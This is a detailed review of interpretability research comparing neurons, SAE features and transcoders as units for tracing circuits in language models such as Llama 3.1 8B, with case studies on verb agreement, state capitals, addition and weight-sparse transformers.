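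In the example, the gradient is 2 over the first quarter of the path and 0 over the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is correct. In practice the average is estimated from a limited number of sample points, and Arora and colleagues used ten. With ten evenly spaced points ending at 4, only the first two (0.4 and 0.8) fall below 1, so the estimated average is 0.4 and the estimated score is 1.6. More points give a better estimate, but each requires its own backward pass.

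IG was originally designed to score a model's inputs, and there are several ways to adapt it to units inside the model. Arora and colleagues use the version from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which moves the internal activation itself along the path. Another version moves the input from one prompt to the other and lets the neuron's activation change as a result. Arora and colleagues point out that these adaptations may not keep the mathematical properties that justified the original method.

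### RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass because it changes how the gradient is calculated. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues derived it in *RelP* (2025) from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and adopted the name. They say they are the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons.

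The score is still the activation difference times a gradient, but the gradient comes from a replacement model. On the prompt in question this gives exactly the same output as the real model, but it is much closer to linear. The procedure is:

1. Run the model normally on the prompt.
2. Freeze three quantities at the values they took in that run: the number each normalisation layer divides by, the attention weights, and the factor σ(z) in Swish(z) = z·σ(z). The backward pass treats them as constants.
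3. In every gated MLP, halve the gradient where the gate branch and the up branch multiply each other.
4. Run one backward pass and multiply each neuron's gradient by its activation difference.

The third step, the half rule, halves the gradients through a neuron's gate and up branches so that credit isn't counted twice. Suppose the gate branch is 3 and the up branch is 2. With σ(3) frozen at 0.95, the neuron's activation is 0.95 × 3 × 2 = 5.7. Value times gradient gives the gate branch a credit of 3 × (0.95 × 2) = 5.7 and the up branch a credit of 2 × (0.95 × 3) = 5.7. The total is 11.4, twice the activation, and halving both gradients brings it back to 5.7. Without the rule, credit would double each time a path went through a gated MLP, so a path through five of them would get 32 times the credit it should.

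Arora and colleagues prove that, under the half rule, the scores of a layer's inputs add up to its output. (This property is also called completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit.) The proof applies to scores measured from zero. When the score uses the difference between two prompts, as in their main experiment, the sum may not be exact, because the frozen quantities would have different values on the changed prompt.

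Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Because the researchers summed the scores over all the dimensions of each output, the experiment is good evidence that RelP finds the right layers and positions, but weaker evidence that it ranks single neurons correctly.

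Arora and colleagues also tried RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers. RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as that of EAP, which uses ordinary gradients, although they call RelP the best method there. Two versions of IG had errors of 0.10 and 0.16. Any advantage RelP has over simpler methods seems to depend on which units are scored.

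### Verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

The main experiment uses four sentence templates from Marks and colleagues. The model has to continue each with a verb that agrees with the right noun:

- "The parents": "are"
- "The athlete that the managers": "like"
- "The athlete that the managers like": "does"
- "The secretaries near the cars": "have"

The changed prompt switches that noun between singular and plural, which changes the correct verb form. For each template, Arora and colleagues ranked the units on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They did this for neurons, for the output dimensions of MLP and attention layers, for the coordinates of the residual stream, and for features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs, and the residual stream. Each circuit contains only one type of unit, so the attention heads run as normal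 in the neuron circuits.

Under IG, circuits of neurons were a hundred times smaller than circuits of output dimensions, even though a layer of this model has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output dimensions. This is because neuron scores have a wider spread with more outliers, so a few neurons account for a large part of the effect. The top-scoring output dimensions were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the top neurons appeared throughout the model's depth.

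SAE features still did somewhat better than neurons under IG. With RelP that gap closed, and about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

Those 200 are nodes, each of which is a neuron at one token position. "The secretaries near the cars" has six positions including the start-of-text marker, so there are about 2.75 million possible nodes, and the circuit uses less than 0.01% of them. The circuit can contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons, because the same neuron can appear at several positions. In a 500-node circuit that Arora and colleagues list for this template, neuron 12056 of layer 19 appears three times, at "secretaries", "near" and "cars".

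Scoring neurons separately at each position makes circuits smaller, since a neuron can be ablated wherever it isn't needed. But this works only because the prompts follow a template that always puts the subject in the same place. In ordinary text, a given position has no fixed role, so researchers would have to trace a new circuit for each prompt or score neurons over all positions.

### Without changed prompts, and in other models

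Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with zero in place of v(x′), which removes the need for a changed prompt. A neuron's score is then its activation times the gradient. Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than the other units, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than IG. Both findings held whether they evaluated the circuits with mean or zero ablation.

They present this as a step towards messy real-world data, but it is a small one. The prompts still came from the same four templates, and the measure was still the difference between a known right verb and a known wrong one. The experiment shows that the ranking doesn't need a paired prompt, but not that the method works on natural text.

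Results were similar in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Neuron circuits in the 2B model were again about 100 times smaller than those made of output dimensions, and it made little difference whether the SAEs had 16,000 or 65,000 features. Arora and colleagues describe the neurons there as "competitive" with SAE features and as approaching their performance, a more cautious claim than they make for Llama.

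### How far the ranking depends on the method

We could learn little about a model from a neuron ranking if another reasonable scoring method picked different neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) gives some evidence of agreement between methods in Pythia-1B, an open model. RelP and IG shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, an IoU of 0.79. The paper's final circuit, found by testing candidates causally, has 18 neurons, all of which ranked in the top 35 under both methods.

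Scoring methods agree much less further down the ranking. In another of the paper's comparisons, two methods shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024, an IoU of 0.21. The top few dozen neurons therefore seem fairly robust to the choice of score, but the membership of a thousand-neuron circuit depends a lot on it.

### Connections between neurons

Arora and colleagues also scored the edges between neurons to estimate how much of the logit difference runs through each connection. They first multiplied the source neuron's activation by the gradient of the target's activation with respect to it, which estimates how much of the target's activation came from the source. They then divided this by the target's activation and multiplied the result by the target's score. For example, if a target neuron has an activation of 2.0, of which 0.5 came from the source, and a score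 of 0.6, the edge's score is (0.5 / 2.0) × 0.6 = 0.15.

A source neuron can affect a target directly or through neurons in the layers between them. Blocking the gradient at the intermediate MLPs restricts RelP to the direct effect. This version did best, ahead of IG and RelP without the block. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same authors, computes its edges in a similar way.

To keep the number of edges manageable, Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons. Direct RelP then reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but they also report up to 500,000 candidates, which would make it 20%. The 500,000 looks right, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. Some pairs cannot be connected, such as two neurons in the same layer, so the true share is probably a little above 20%. Counting every pair in both directions would give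 10%.

Even the lower figure, a hundred thousand edges among a thousand neurons, gives each neuron an average of 100 incoming connections, too many for anyone to read as a diagram. The sparsity in the paper's title applies far more to the neurons than to the connections between them.

### The case for learned features

Most recent work on circuits uses learned features. Marks and colleagues argue that circuits built from heads and neurons are unsuitable for many practical purposes because these units are polysemantic and hard to interpret. They instead used SAE features, which a person can interpret individually, and improved a classifier by ablating the features that a human judged irrelevant to its task.

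Transcoders are closely related to SAEs, which reconstruct a layer's activations. A transcoder instead takes an MLP layer's input and is trained to produce nearly the same output as the layer, using a small number of active features. Transcoders make it easier to trace how features in one layer affect features in the next.

There was also evidence that learned features give smaller circuits. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance on verb agreement, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. They used both RelP and IG, so a better scoring method did not close the gap. But the "neurons" in that comparison were probably output dimensions, in which case the choice of unit mattered more than the choice of scoring method.

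Arora and colleagues raise three objections to learned features. First, an SAE only approximates the activations it rewrites, and whatever it misses goes into an error term that nobody can interpret. Second, one concept may split into several narrow features, or a general feature may stop responding to cases that a more specific one has absorbed. Third, someone has to train an SAE for every layer, and again for every checkpoint to follow a model through training. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

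### What the tie does and doesn't establish

The SAEs for Llama came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the residual stream has coordinates. Other SAEs might have done better, although the Gemma results suggest that width alone matters little. The benchmark included no transcoders, which Arora and colleagues compare with neurons only through case studies, such as one on state capitals.

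Counting nodes also favors the SAEs in one way, because the evaluation followed earlier practice and let a circuit include the error term as a single node, even though that term is a vector containing everything the SAE failed to capture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that removing the residual stream error terms in Pythia-70M severely damaged the model's performance, while removing those for MLP and attention outputs did less harm.

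The narrow task makes neurons look better. All four templates test the same contrast, singular against plural, with two possible answers and 40 test pairs per template. Everything else about the prompts stays more or less constant, and mean ablation preserves whatever is constant. A neuron that also responds to something unrelated will therefore seem to respond only to grammatical number, because the unrelated thing never varies. For example, one of the highest-scoring neurons in the "secretaries" circuit activates positively on English "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The benchmark also doesn't test whether ablating the 200 nodes would damage other abilities.

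Equal sparsity means that controlling this choice of verb takes about as many neurons as SAE features, but the neurons may still be harder to understand. Two hundred polysemantic neurons could produce the same curve as two hundred features with one clear meaning each. Arora and colleagues list as a limitation that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

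Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, compared the interpretability of neurons and transcoder features more directly. They traced circuits in Gemma 2 2B for 100 prompts about capital cities, once with each type of unit. A language model described each unit and then sorted the units into meaningful groups. It could place 60.2% of the transcoder features in a group but only 21.6% of the neurons.

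Neurons compare better on absolute counts. On average, 32 of the 148 neurons in a neuron circuit went into groups, compared with 27 of the 45 features in a transcoder circuit. The two methods therefore found about the same amount of interpretable material, but the average neuron circuit also contained 116 neurons that didn't fit into any group. Part of that difference comes from the cutoffs, since Patel and colleagues kept the top 150 neurons in each circuit and pruned the transcoder circuits by a different rule.

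They also found that a good interpretability score can be misleading. On addition problems, the groups of transcoder features did well on automated tests, with 87% accuracy on a ten-way choice, but only 12 of 1,885 group names referred to a step in the arithmetic. Most simply named a digit or symbol in the prompt. Learned features therefore have this problem too, not just neurons.

### Are transcoder features neurons anyway?

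The most substantial reply so far, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), suggests that the two kinds of unit overlap. It examines 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and calls a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely match those of one neuron. Two thirds of the way through the smallest Gemma 3 model, neuron features made up 5.9% of the transcoder's features but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, they made up 37.1% and 82.8%. They were much rarer in early layers.

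Neuron features were also the most likely to reappear when a transcoder was retrained from a different random starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in this way. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. That share was higher in smaller dictionaries, at 78% for one with 32,000 features. In one of their two training setups, many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting values.

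A further test compared Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output of a layer changes with each input. The similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone matched this score, while the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. The test somewhat favours neurons, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. Still, features that captured real combinations of neurons should have increased the similarity.

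Neurons did worse than transcoders in some comparisons. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and measured how well the model still worked. Gemma 3 4B worked poorly until they trained a linear correction for each layer. With the correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, but the layer outputs were less accurate. Needing this correction weakens the argument that neurons require no training. The comparison was also uneven, because they trained the correction partly on the same measure of predictions they used to judge it, and apparently didn't train the transcoders on that measure.

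An automated test of interpretability measured whether the texts that activate a unit have something distinctive in common. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the test included weaker ones. A circuit built from the highest-ranked neurons for a prompt may contain both strongly and weakly active neurons.

Rare, specific things were even harder to isolate in single neurons. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it. The best neurons separated text with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. But the text that activated each unit most contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons, because the neurons also responded to many other things.

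In Shabalin and Piotrowski's example circuit, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons are active in layer 22. No single neuron there stands for the colour, but the transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons into a clean "red". The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve some real polysemanticity, but they are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

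## What the neurons behind single behaviours do

A ranking shows which neurons matter for a behaviour but not what each one contributes. To find that out, researchers describe the neurons in words, then change their activations and check whether the output changes as the descriptions suggest. They have done this for state capitals, addition and a few other tasks, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

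### How a neuron gets a description

The model has too many neurons for people to describe, so researchers use other language models to describe them. The usual procedure comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). One model, the explainer, reads passages in which a neuron was strongly active and proposes a description. A second model, the simulator, gets only the description and the text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the better the description scores.

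*ADAG* measures the match with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly. Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "The old cars need paint" are 0, 0, 3, 1 and 0. The simulator, told that the neuron responds to plural nouns, predicts 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.94, even though 8 is far from 3, because it depends only on the pattern across tokens.

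The descriptions of Llama's neurons come from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Each neuron has one description for its positive activations and another for its negative ones. For each description, a language model wrote 20 candidates, and Choi and colleagues kept the one from which the simulator best predicted the neuron's activations.

A high score means that the description predicts where the neuron is active in ordinary text. It doesn't show what the neuron does to the output, and it may reveal little about the neuron's part in a particular task. In the verb-agreement circuit, for example, the highest-scoring neuron at the word "secretaries" in the template "The secretaries near the cars" is neuron 12056 of layer 19. The automatic description of its negative activations begins "direct references to objects or concepts", which has no obvious connection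 to grammar. When Arora and colleagues read the neuron's strongest examples, they found that it was negative on plural subjects in English, such as "they". Its positive activations seemed to mark plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese, though less cleanly. They had an advantage over the explainer because they knew that the circuit was about singular and plural and could look for that.

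Descriptions also depend heavily on a neuron's strongest activations, so they may not fit a prompt on which the neuron is only weakly active.

### State capitals

Answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had used a type of transcoder to find features for both steps in Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in Llama's neurons.

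They wrote 50 such questions and began the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the next token would start the answer. They scored the neurons with RelP, taking the sum of the five highest logits as the output to explain, and kept those whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. From these they picked out by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups:

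| Group | Neurons | Layers | What the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "Capital" in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "State" in English and other languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | (not given) |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | The word "capital", in all four |
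| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Words ending in "un", for one of them |

Arora and colleagues find it striking that these groups match the categories in the earlier study, which used a different model and different units. But they already knew those categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, so the match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Some of the neurons' descriptions also don't fully support their group names. A neuron that responds mainly to Houston may well help with Dallas, but its description alone wouldn't have put it in a group called "Dallas".

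The stronger evidence comes from steering, which multiplies the activations of every neuron in a group by a number α. Setting α to 0 removes the group's contribution, 2 doubles it, and a negative value reverses it. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fit the groups' names. For example, when Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

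For each group, they chose one α between −4 and 4 and reported the result at that value, so "five of the six groups changed the answer" means that steering each of those five changed it at some strength. Multiplying by −4 can push neurons well outside their normal range. They didn't report how the same steering affects random groups of neurons from the circuit.

Neuron 8079 of layer 23 belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its description is about the word "is" in connection with state capitals. One experiment steered this neuron alone on all 50 questions, varying the steering parameter α from 0 to 2 and measuring the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

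Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the step from state to capital happens inside the model's hidden layers. The result fits the name "say a capital" well, but it doesn't show what the neuron computes. The neuron might help the model look up Austin from Texas. Or the model might already have both names available, and the neuron makes it more likely to choose the capital. Steering would produce "Texas" in either case.

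### Twelve neurons left out

Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand. These neurons appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. The researchers judged that these neurons carry no useful information about a specific task because they are always active.

Another of the paper's experiments, on how the model infers a user's gender, gives some reason for doubt. Seven of the 12 neurons appear in its results, and none of the seven has an automatic description. Their average scores are between about 3% and 14% of the output being explained, while a neuron needed only 0.5% to enter the capitals circuit. Six of them scored lower on nearly all the prompts about non-binary users than on the others, so their contribution did vary with the task. Omitting such neurons makes a circuit easier to read but leaves some of its largest contributions unexplained.

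### Automating the selection

*ADAG* automates the selection of neurons. It traces the circuits for all 50 questions, groups the neurons and labels each group.

The passages used to label neurons, which are those that activate them strongly, show mainly the text just before the token where a neuron is active. That text is often not enough to explain the activation. In a test on 128 random neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. A neuron can also affect predictions made at later tokens. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the prediction was made.

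ADAG therefore gives each neuron two lists of numbers for each prompt. The input list shows how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt, and the output list shows how much the neuron adds to each of the likeliest next tokens. The method then compares neurons in pairs. It calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists, a, and of their output lists, c, sets any negative value to zero, and combines them as

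similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with a = 0.9, but one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, with c = −0.5. Their similarity is zero, so the method tends to put them in separate clusters. A plain average of a and c would instead give 0.2. Each pair's similarity is averaged over the prompts in which both neurons appear, and a clustering algorithm then groups similar neurons.

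This nearly eliminated groups whose members work against each other. With 64 groups, 0.0% of pairs (rounded) had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard method. But the groups were poorly separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.19. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when clusters overlap. The researchers also set the number of groups by hand, and another number would have given different groups, so the boundaries between them may not match any in the model.

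To test the labelling, the researchers had an expert describe eight groups that people had already put together, then scored the expert's descriptions and the language model's with the same simulators. The two scored about the same on inputs (0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the language model), but the language model scored higher on outputs (0.812 against 0.648). The language model had an advantage in this comparison, because it got 20 attempts per group and the researchers kept whichever description the simulator scored highest.

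### What removing the groups did

For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. The researchers set the activations in each of the circuit's 25 groups to zero, one group at a time. Only removing the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer, which became "Texas" at 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group had the next largest effect, lowering "Austin" to 52.7% and raising "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Both changes fit the groups' labels. Most of the other groups made almost no difference when removed, including many labelled with the names of other states.

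Another group is labelled "state name bias", which suggests that removing it should make state names less likely. This happened on one question but not on another. On the question whose answer is Atlanta, the model tends to say "Georgia", which had a probability of about 63% when the researchers removed groups that matter little. Removing the "state name bias" group lowered "Georgia" to 34.0% and put the correct answer, "Atlanta", first at 43.6%. On the question about Los Angeles, the same removal left "California" at under 2%, about where it had been. "Los" rose from around 3% to 14.6%, while "Sacramento" fell.

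The labels for these groups are not very stable. The paper gives two sets of short labels, and they often differ. One group is labelled "western state capitals" in one place and "Montana capitals" in another, and a second is labelled both "Los Angeles California" and "state tokens". A language model wrote the short labels by summarising longer descriptions, some of which are garbled. One description of what activates the "Dallas Texas" group gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location.

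The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3 32B, a larger model from Alibaba, and found a cleaner circuit. Two of the 16 groups changed the answer when removed, and the other 14 left "Austin" above 99%. One of the two is labelled "Sacramento S-capitals". That label gives no reason to expect an effect on a question about Dallas, but removing the group reduced "Austin" to 1.0%, and the researchers describe it as a broad group for capitals.

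They also applied the method to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give unsafe medical advice. Steering certain groups made the unsafe answers much more or much less common. Removing one group, whose label mentions urgent medication reminders, stopped them completely. But the researchers concluded that this group seems to handle following instructions in general, so its effect is probably not specific to medical advice.

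### Polysemantic neurons on varied prompts

One project on Gemma 2 2B tried to interpret neurons by comparing their activations across similar prompts. Its author spent about 20 hours on it and calls the results highly experimental. On a single prompt, most neurons peaked at several apparently unrelated words. The author then compared a main prompt about Dallas with five others, each about one idea in it, such as Texas or the word "capital". A minority of neurons responded to the same word or function across prompts.

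These clearer neurons tended to matter most to the output, as measured by activation difference times gradient. The top-ranked neurons also had sharper peaks, averaging 7.95 standard deviations compared with 4.13 for all neurons. But the values for the top-ranked neurons varied widely (a standard deviation of 11.62), so a few extreme ones may account for most of the gap. A sharp peak also doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a clear meaning.

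Single neurons could have large effects here as well. Giving one neuron in layer 19 the value it had on a prompt about Sacramento raised the probability of "Sacramento" from almost zero to 15.4%. Changing the top 100 neurons together shifted the logits by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. But one reader pointed out that sorting neurons by gradient would find some with large effects even if their roles were random. The author replied with a narrower claim, that the ranking finds neurons whose activations are easier to read.

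One neuron in layer 18 shows why a one-line description of a neuron may not be enough. Raising its activation by 0.25 to 2 slightly increased the lead of "Austin" over "the", by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits. Setting the activation to zero reduced the lead, but so did raising the activation a lot. The description "promotes Austin over common words" is therefore true only within a certain range of activations. Someone who tested it by raising the activation to several times its original value might wrongly reject it.

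The author is fairly confident that small sets of neurons with large effects exist, but less confident that they can be interpreted in other tasks and models. The project never got as far as building a system to label neurons automatically, so its interpretations rest on one person's reading of the activations.

### Addition

Addition is a good test of what neurons respond to because researchers can calculate properties of every problem in advance, such as the last digit of the sum. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". On this account, a model adds by combining many simple rules, each of which covers some of the problems, rather than by following a single procedure.

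Arora and colleagues traced Llama's circuits for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then checked whether each neuron's attribution score depended on a property of the sum. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a neuron scores higher on a random problem with the property than on a random problem without it. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score carries no information about the property, while values near 0 or 1 mean it separates the two kinds of problem almost perfectly.

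For each of the ten possible last digits, Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Neuron 10677 of layer 21 reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1. On average, it accounted for 2.40% of the output on those problems and 0.04% on the rest. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and the researchers suggest these neurons may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

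A search over so many neurons might find matches by chance, so they ran the same search for remainders that base-10 addition doesn't require, such as those after dividing by 3 or 7. No neuron tracked either of these, with AUROCs staying between 0.4 and 0.6. Apart from 10, the only divisors with a clear match were 2 and 5, whose remainders depend only on the last digit because both divide 10. This control makes the evidence for the last-digit neurons more convincing than that for the capitals groups, which had no similar check.

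The automatic descriptions would not have led anyone to these neurons. The description of neuron 10677 is about the word "and" before items in a list. Other descriptions make sense only once the neuron's role is known. The description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 is about years such as 2017 and 1797. The description of a neuron for sums with 6 as the tens digit is about Lyndon B. Johnson, the US president for much of the 1960s. These neurons probably respond to a digit wherever it matters, which in ordinary text is more often in a date than in a sum.

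These findings rest on attribution scores, which only estimate a neuron's effect. Arora and colleagues don't report steering the addition neurons, but the ADAG researchers did try it. They sorted the neurons from the same 10,000 problems into 256 groups. When they removed or doubled each group in the circuit for 18 + 24, the top answer was always 42.

Some of the labels still predicted smaller changes. When the researchers removed a group labelled "correct even operand sums", the odd numbers 41 and 43 appeared among the most likely answers, at 2.8% and 1.5%. But removing the group labelled "correct even sums" raised the probability of 40, which is also even, to 7.8%. Another group in this circuit is labelled "first operand 86", although the first number is 18.

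If many rules all favour 42, removing any one of them should leave the answer unchanged. The result is therefore consistent with a bag of heuristics, but also with most of the groups doing very little. Removing several groups at once would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Antonyms and users

Arora and colleagues used the same search in the other two cases in their paper. In the first, the model had to give the opposite of one of six words, such as "big" or "hot", in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons tracked the language of the prompt, and tens tracked the word or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. Word neurons were in the early and middle layers, and scale neurons were only in the middle layers. Language neurons appeared throughout the model, mostly in the last layers.

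Neuron descriptions worked better for the antonym task than for addition. For example, the description of one neuron that tracked "cold" mentions both the German "kalter" and the Spanish "fría". But the researchers found no neuron for the general idea of an opposite, and none that controlled the output language by itself. The antonym task also had no neuron that was important on every prompt, unlike questions about capitals, which had one.

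In the second case, users mentioned something about themselves, such as lifting weights at the gym, and asked for a made-up Wikipedia infobox in which the model had to fill in a gender. One neuron scored higher on every prompt where the model filled in "male" than on any other prompt, and the descriptions of several of the neurons mention gender. Arora and colleagues call the dataset relatively contrived, because the format forces the model to state a guess it might not otherwise have made. They also found that the guess has no fixed token position, which makes it hard to read off in a normal conversation.

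### How often the names predicted an effect

| Case | What the search found | What got a name | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Arora and colleagues | 257 neurons for the Dallas question | 23 neurons, in six groups | Five groups changed the top answer at chosen strengths |
| Capitals, *ADAG* | 25 groups for the Dallas question | All 25 | One changed the top answer, as its label suggests |
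| Addition, Arora and colleagues | At least one neuron for each last digit | Each neuron, by its digit | Not reported |
| Addition, *ADAG* | 256 groups over all problems | All 256 | None changed the answer to 18 + 24 |
| Antonyms, Arora and colleagues | Hundreds of neurons for language, tens for meaning | Each neuron, by what it tracks | No single neuron controlled the language |

The names given to neurons have best predicted their effects when the neurons control what kind of answer the model gives. Both capitals studies found such neurons, one by hand and one automatically, and steering them made the model answer with a state instead of a capital. Among these cases, this agreement is the best evidence that a small set of neurons has a role people can describe. However, the two studies used the same model and circuit-tracing method, so they are not fully independent.

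Checking whether the top answer changes is also a crude test. A group of neurons can have exactly the effect its name describes, yet removing it may not change the answer because other neurons have the same effect. This may be happening with addition problems. A better test would be to predict which tokens will gain and lose probability before removing a group, then compare the result with that of removing other groups of the same size. Even in the capitals circuit, where the names did best, the 23 named neurons are only 9% of the 257 that the search found for a single question.

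## Circuits in models trained with sparse weights

The search may have wrongly included the unnamed neurons in the capitals circuit. Or the model may spread the task over neurons that have no simple description, in which case a better search wouldn't help much.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the model as well as the search for circuits. They trained small transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned these models and ordinary "dense" ones in the same way. If the sparse models give much simpler circuits, part of the difficulty of finding simple circuits in dense models lies in the models themselves.

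### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, which the paper calls channels. The models were trained on Python code generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

Training starts with dense weights. After each update, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two of the four weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.02, they become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The number it keeps usually falls steadily over the first half of training, and the sparsest models end up with about one nonzero weight in a thousand. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if a single update makes it large enough to keep.

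Gao and colleagues also tried the Hard Concrete gate, which Haider and colleagues used for masks, but it gave slightly worse models at every level of sparsity.

Two other design choices make the circuits simpler. At each point in the network, only the largest quarter of the activations stay nonzero. A separate dense table scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

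### Pruning to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. A node in a circuit can be a single neuron, a single query, key or value channel in an attention head, or a single residual-stream coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to. Every nonzero weight between two nodes in the circuit is an edge.

The search learns a mask over the nodes, much like the methods described earlier. Its loss combines the task error and the number of nodes kept. It mean-ablates the other nodes by setting each to its average over the pretraining data, which is stricter than using its average over the task's prompts.

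The researchers rejected interchange ablation because it would have missed some nodes they wanted, such as those that copy a variable's name when both prompts in a pair use the same name.

The result is the smallest circuit the search finds with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right continuation. An automatic tuner makes 256 pruning runs for each model and task to find this circuit. A final step rescales and shifts the circuit's logits, but Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this is justified.

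### A circuit for closing strings

One circuit decides how to close a string. After `print("hello`, the model should produce `")`, and after `print('hello` it should produce `')`. The opening bracket and quote mark form a single token, so the model has to recall which of two tokens it saw. Gao and colleagues describe the steps as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron is positive on both opening tokens. A "quote type classifier" neuron is positive on the double quote and negative on the single quote.
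2. Head 82 in attention layer 10 uses the detector as its key. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote.
3. The same head uses the classifier as its value. It therefore copies a positive number to the last token if the string began with a double quote, and a negative number if it began with a single quote.
4. This number raises the score of the matching closing token.

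The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The paper's text describes the detector and the classifier as neurons, but its diagram labels them as residual channels. The diagram is probably right about the classifier, because neurons in this model use GELU, a smooth relative of max(0, z) that never goes below about −0.17. If so, the two neurons would write the signals, and the channels would carry them to the head.

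The researchers checked parts of this account on ordinary code. Fixing the query at a constant value raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so a constant accounts for most of the query's effect. The coordinate that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though the researchers chose this coordinate as an especially clean example.

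The two neurons and the head's two channels together have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while a single neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536.

### A prediction about the whole model

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If 2 of the first 10 tokens are open brackets, the average is 0.2, but it falls to 0.05 after 30 more tokens without one. The model is therefore likely to close a long nested list with one bracket by mistake.

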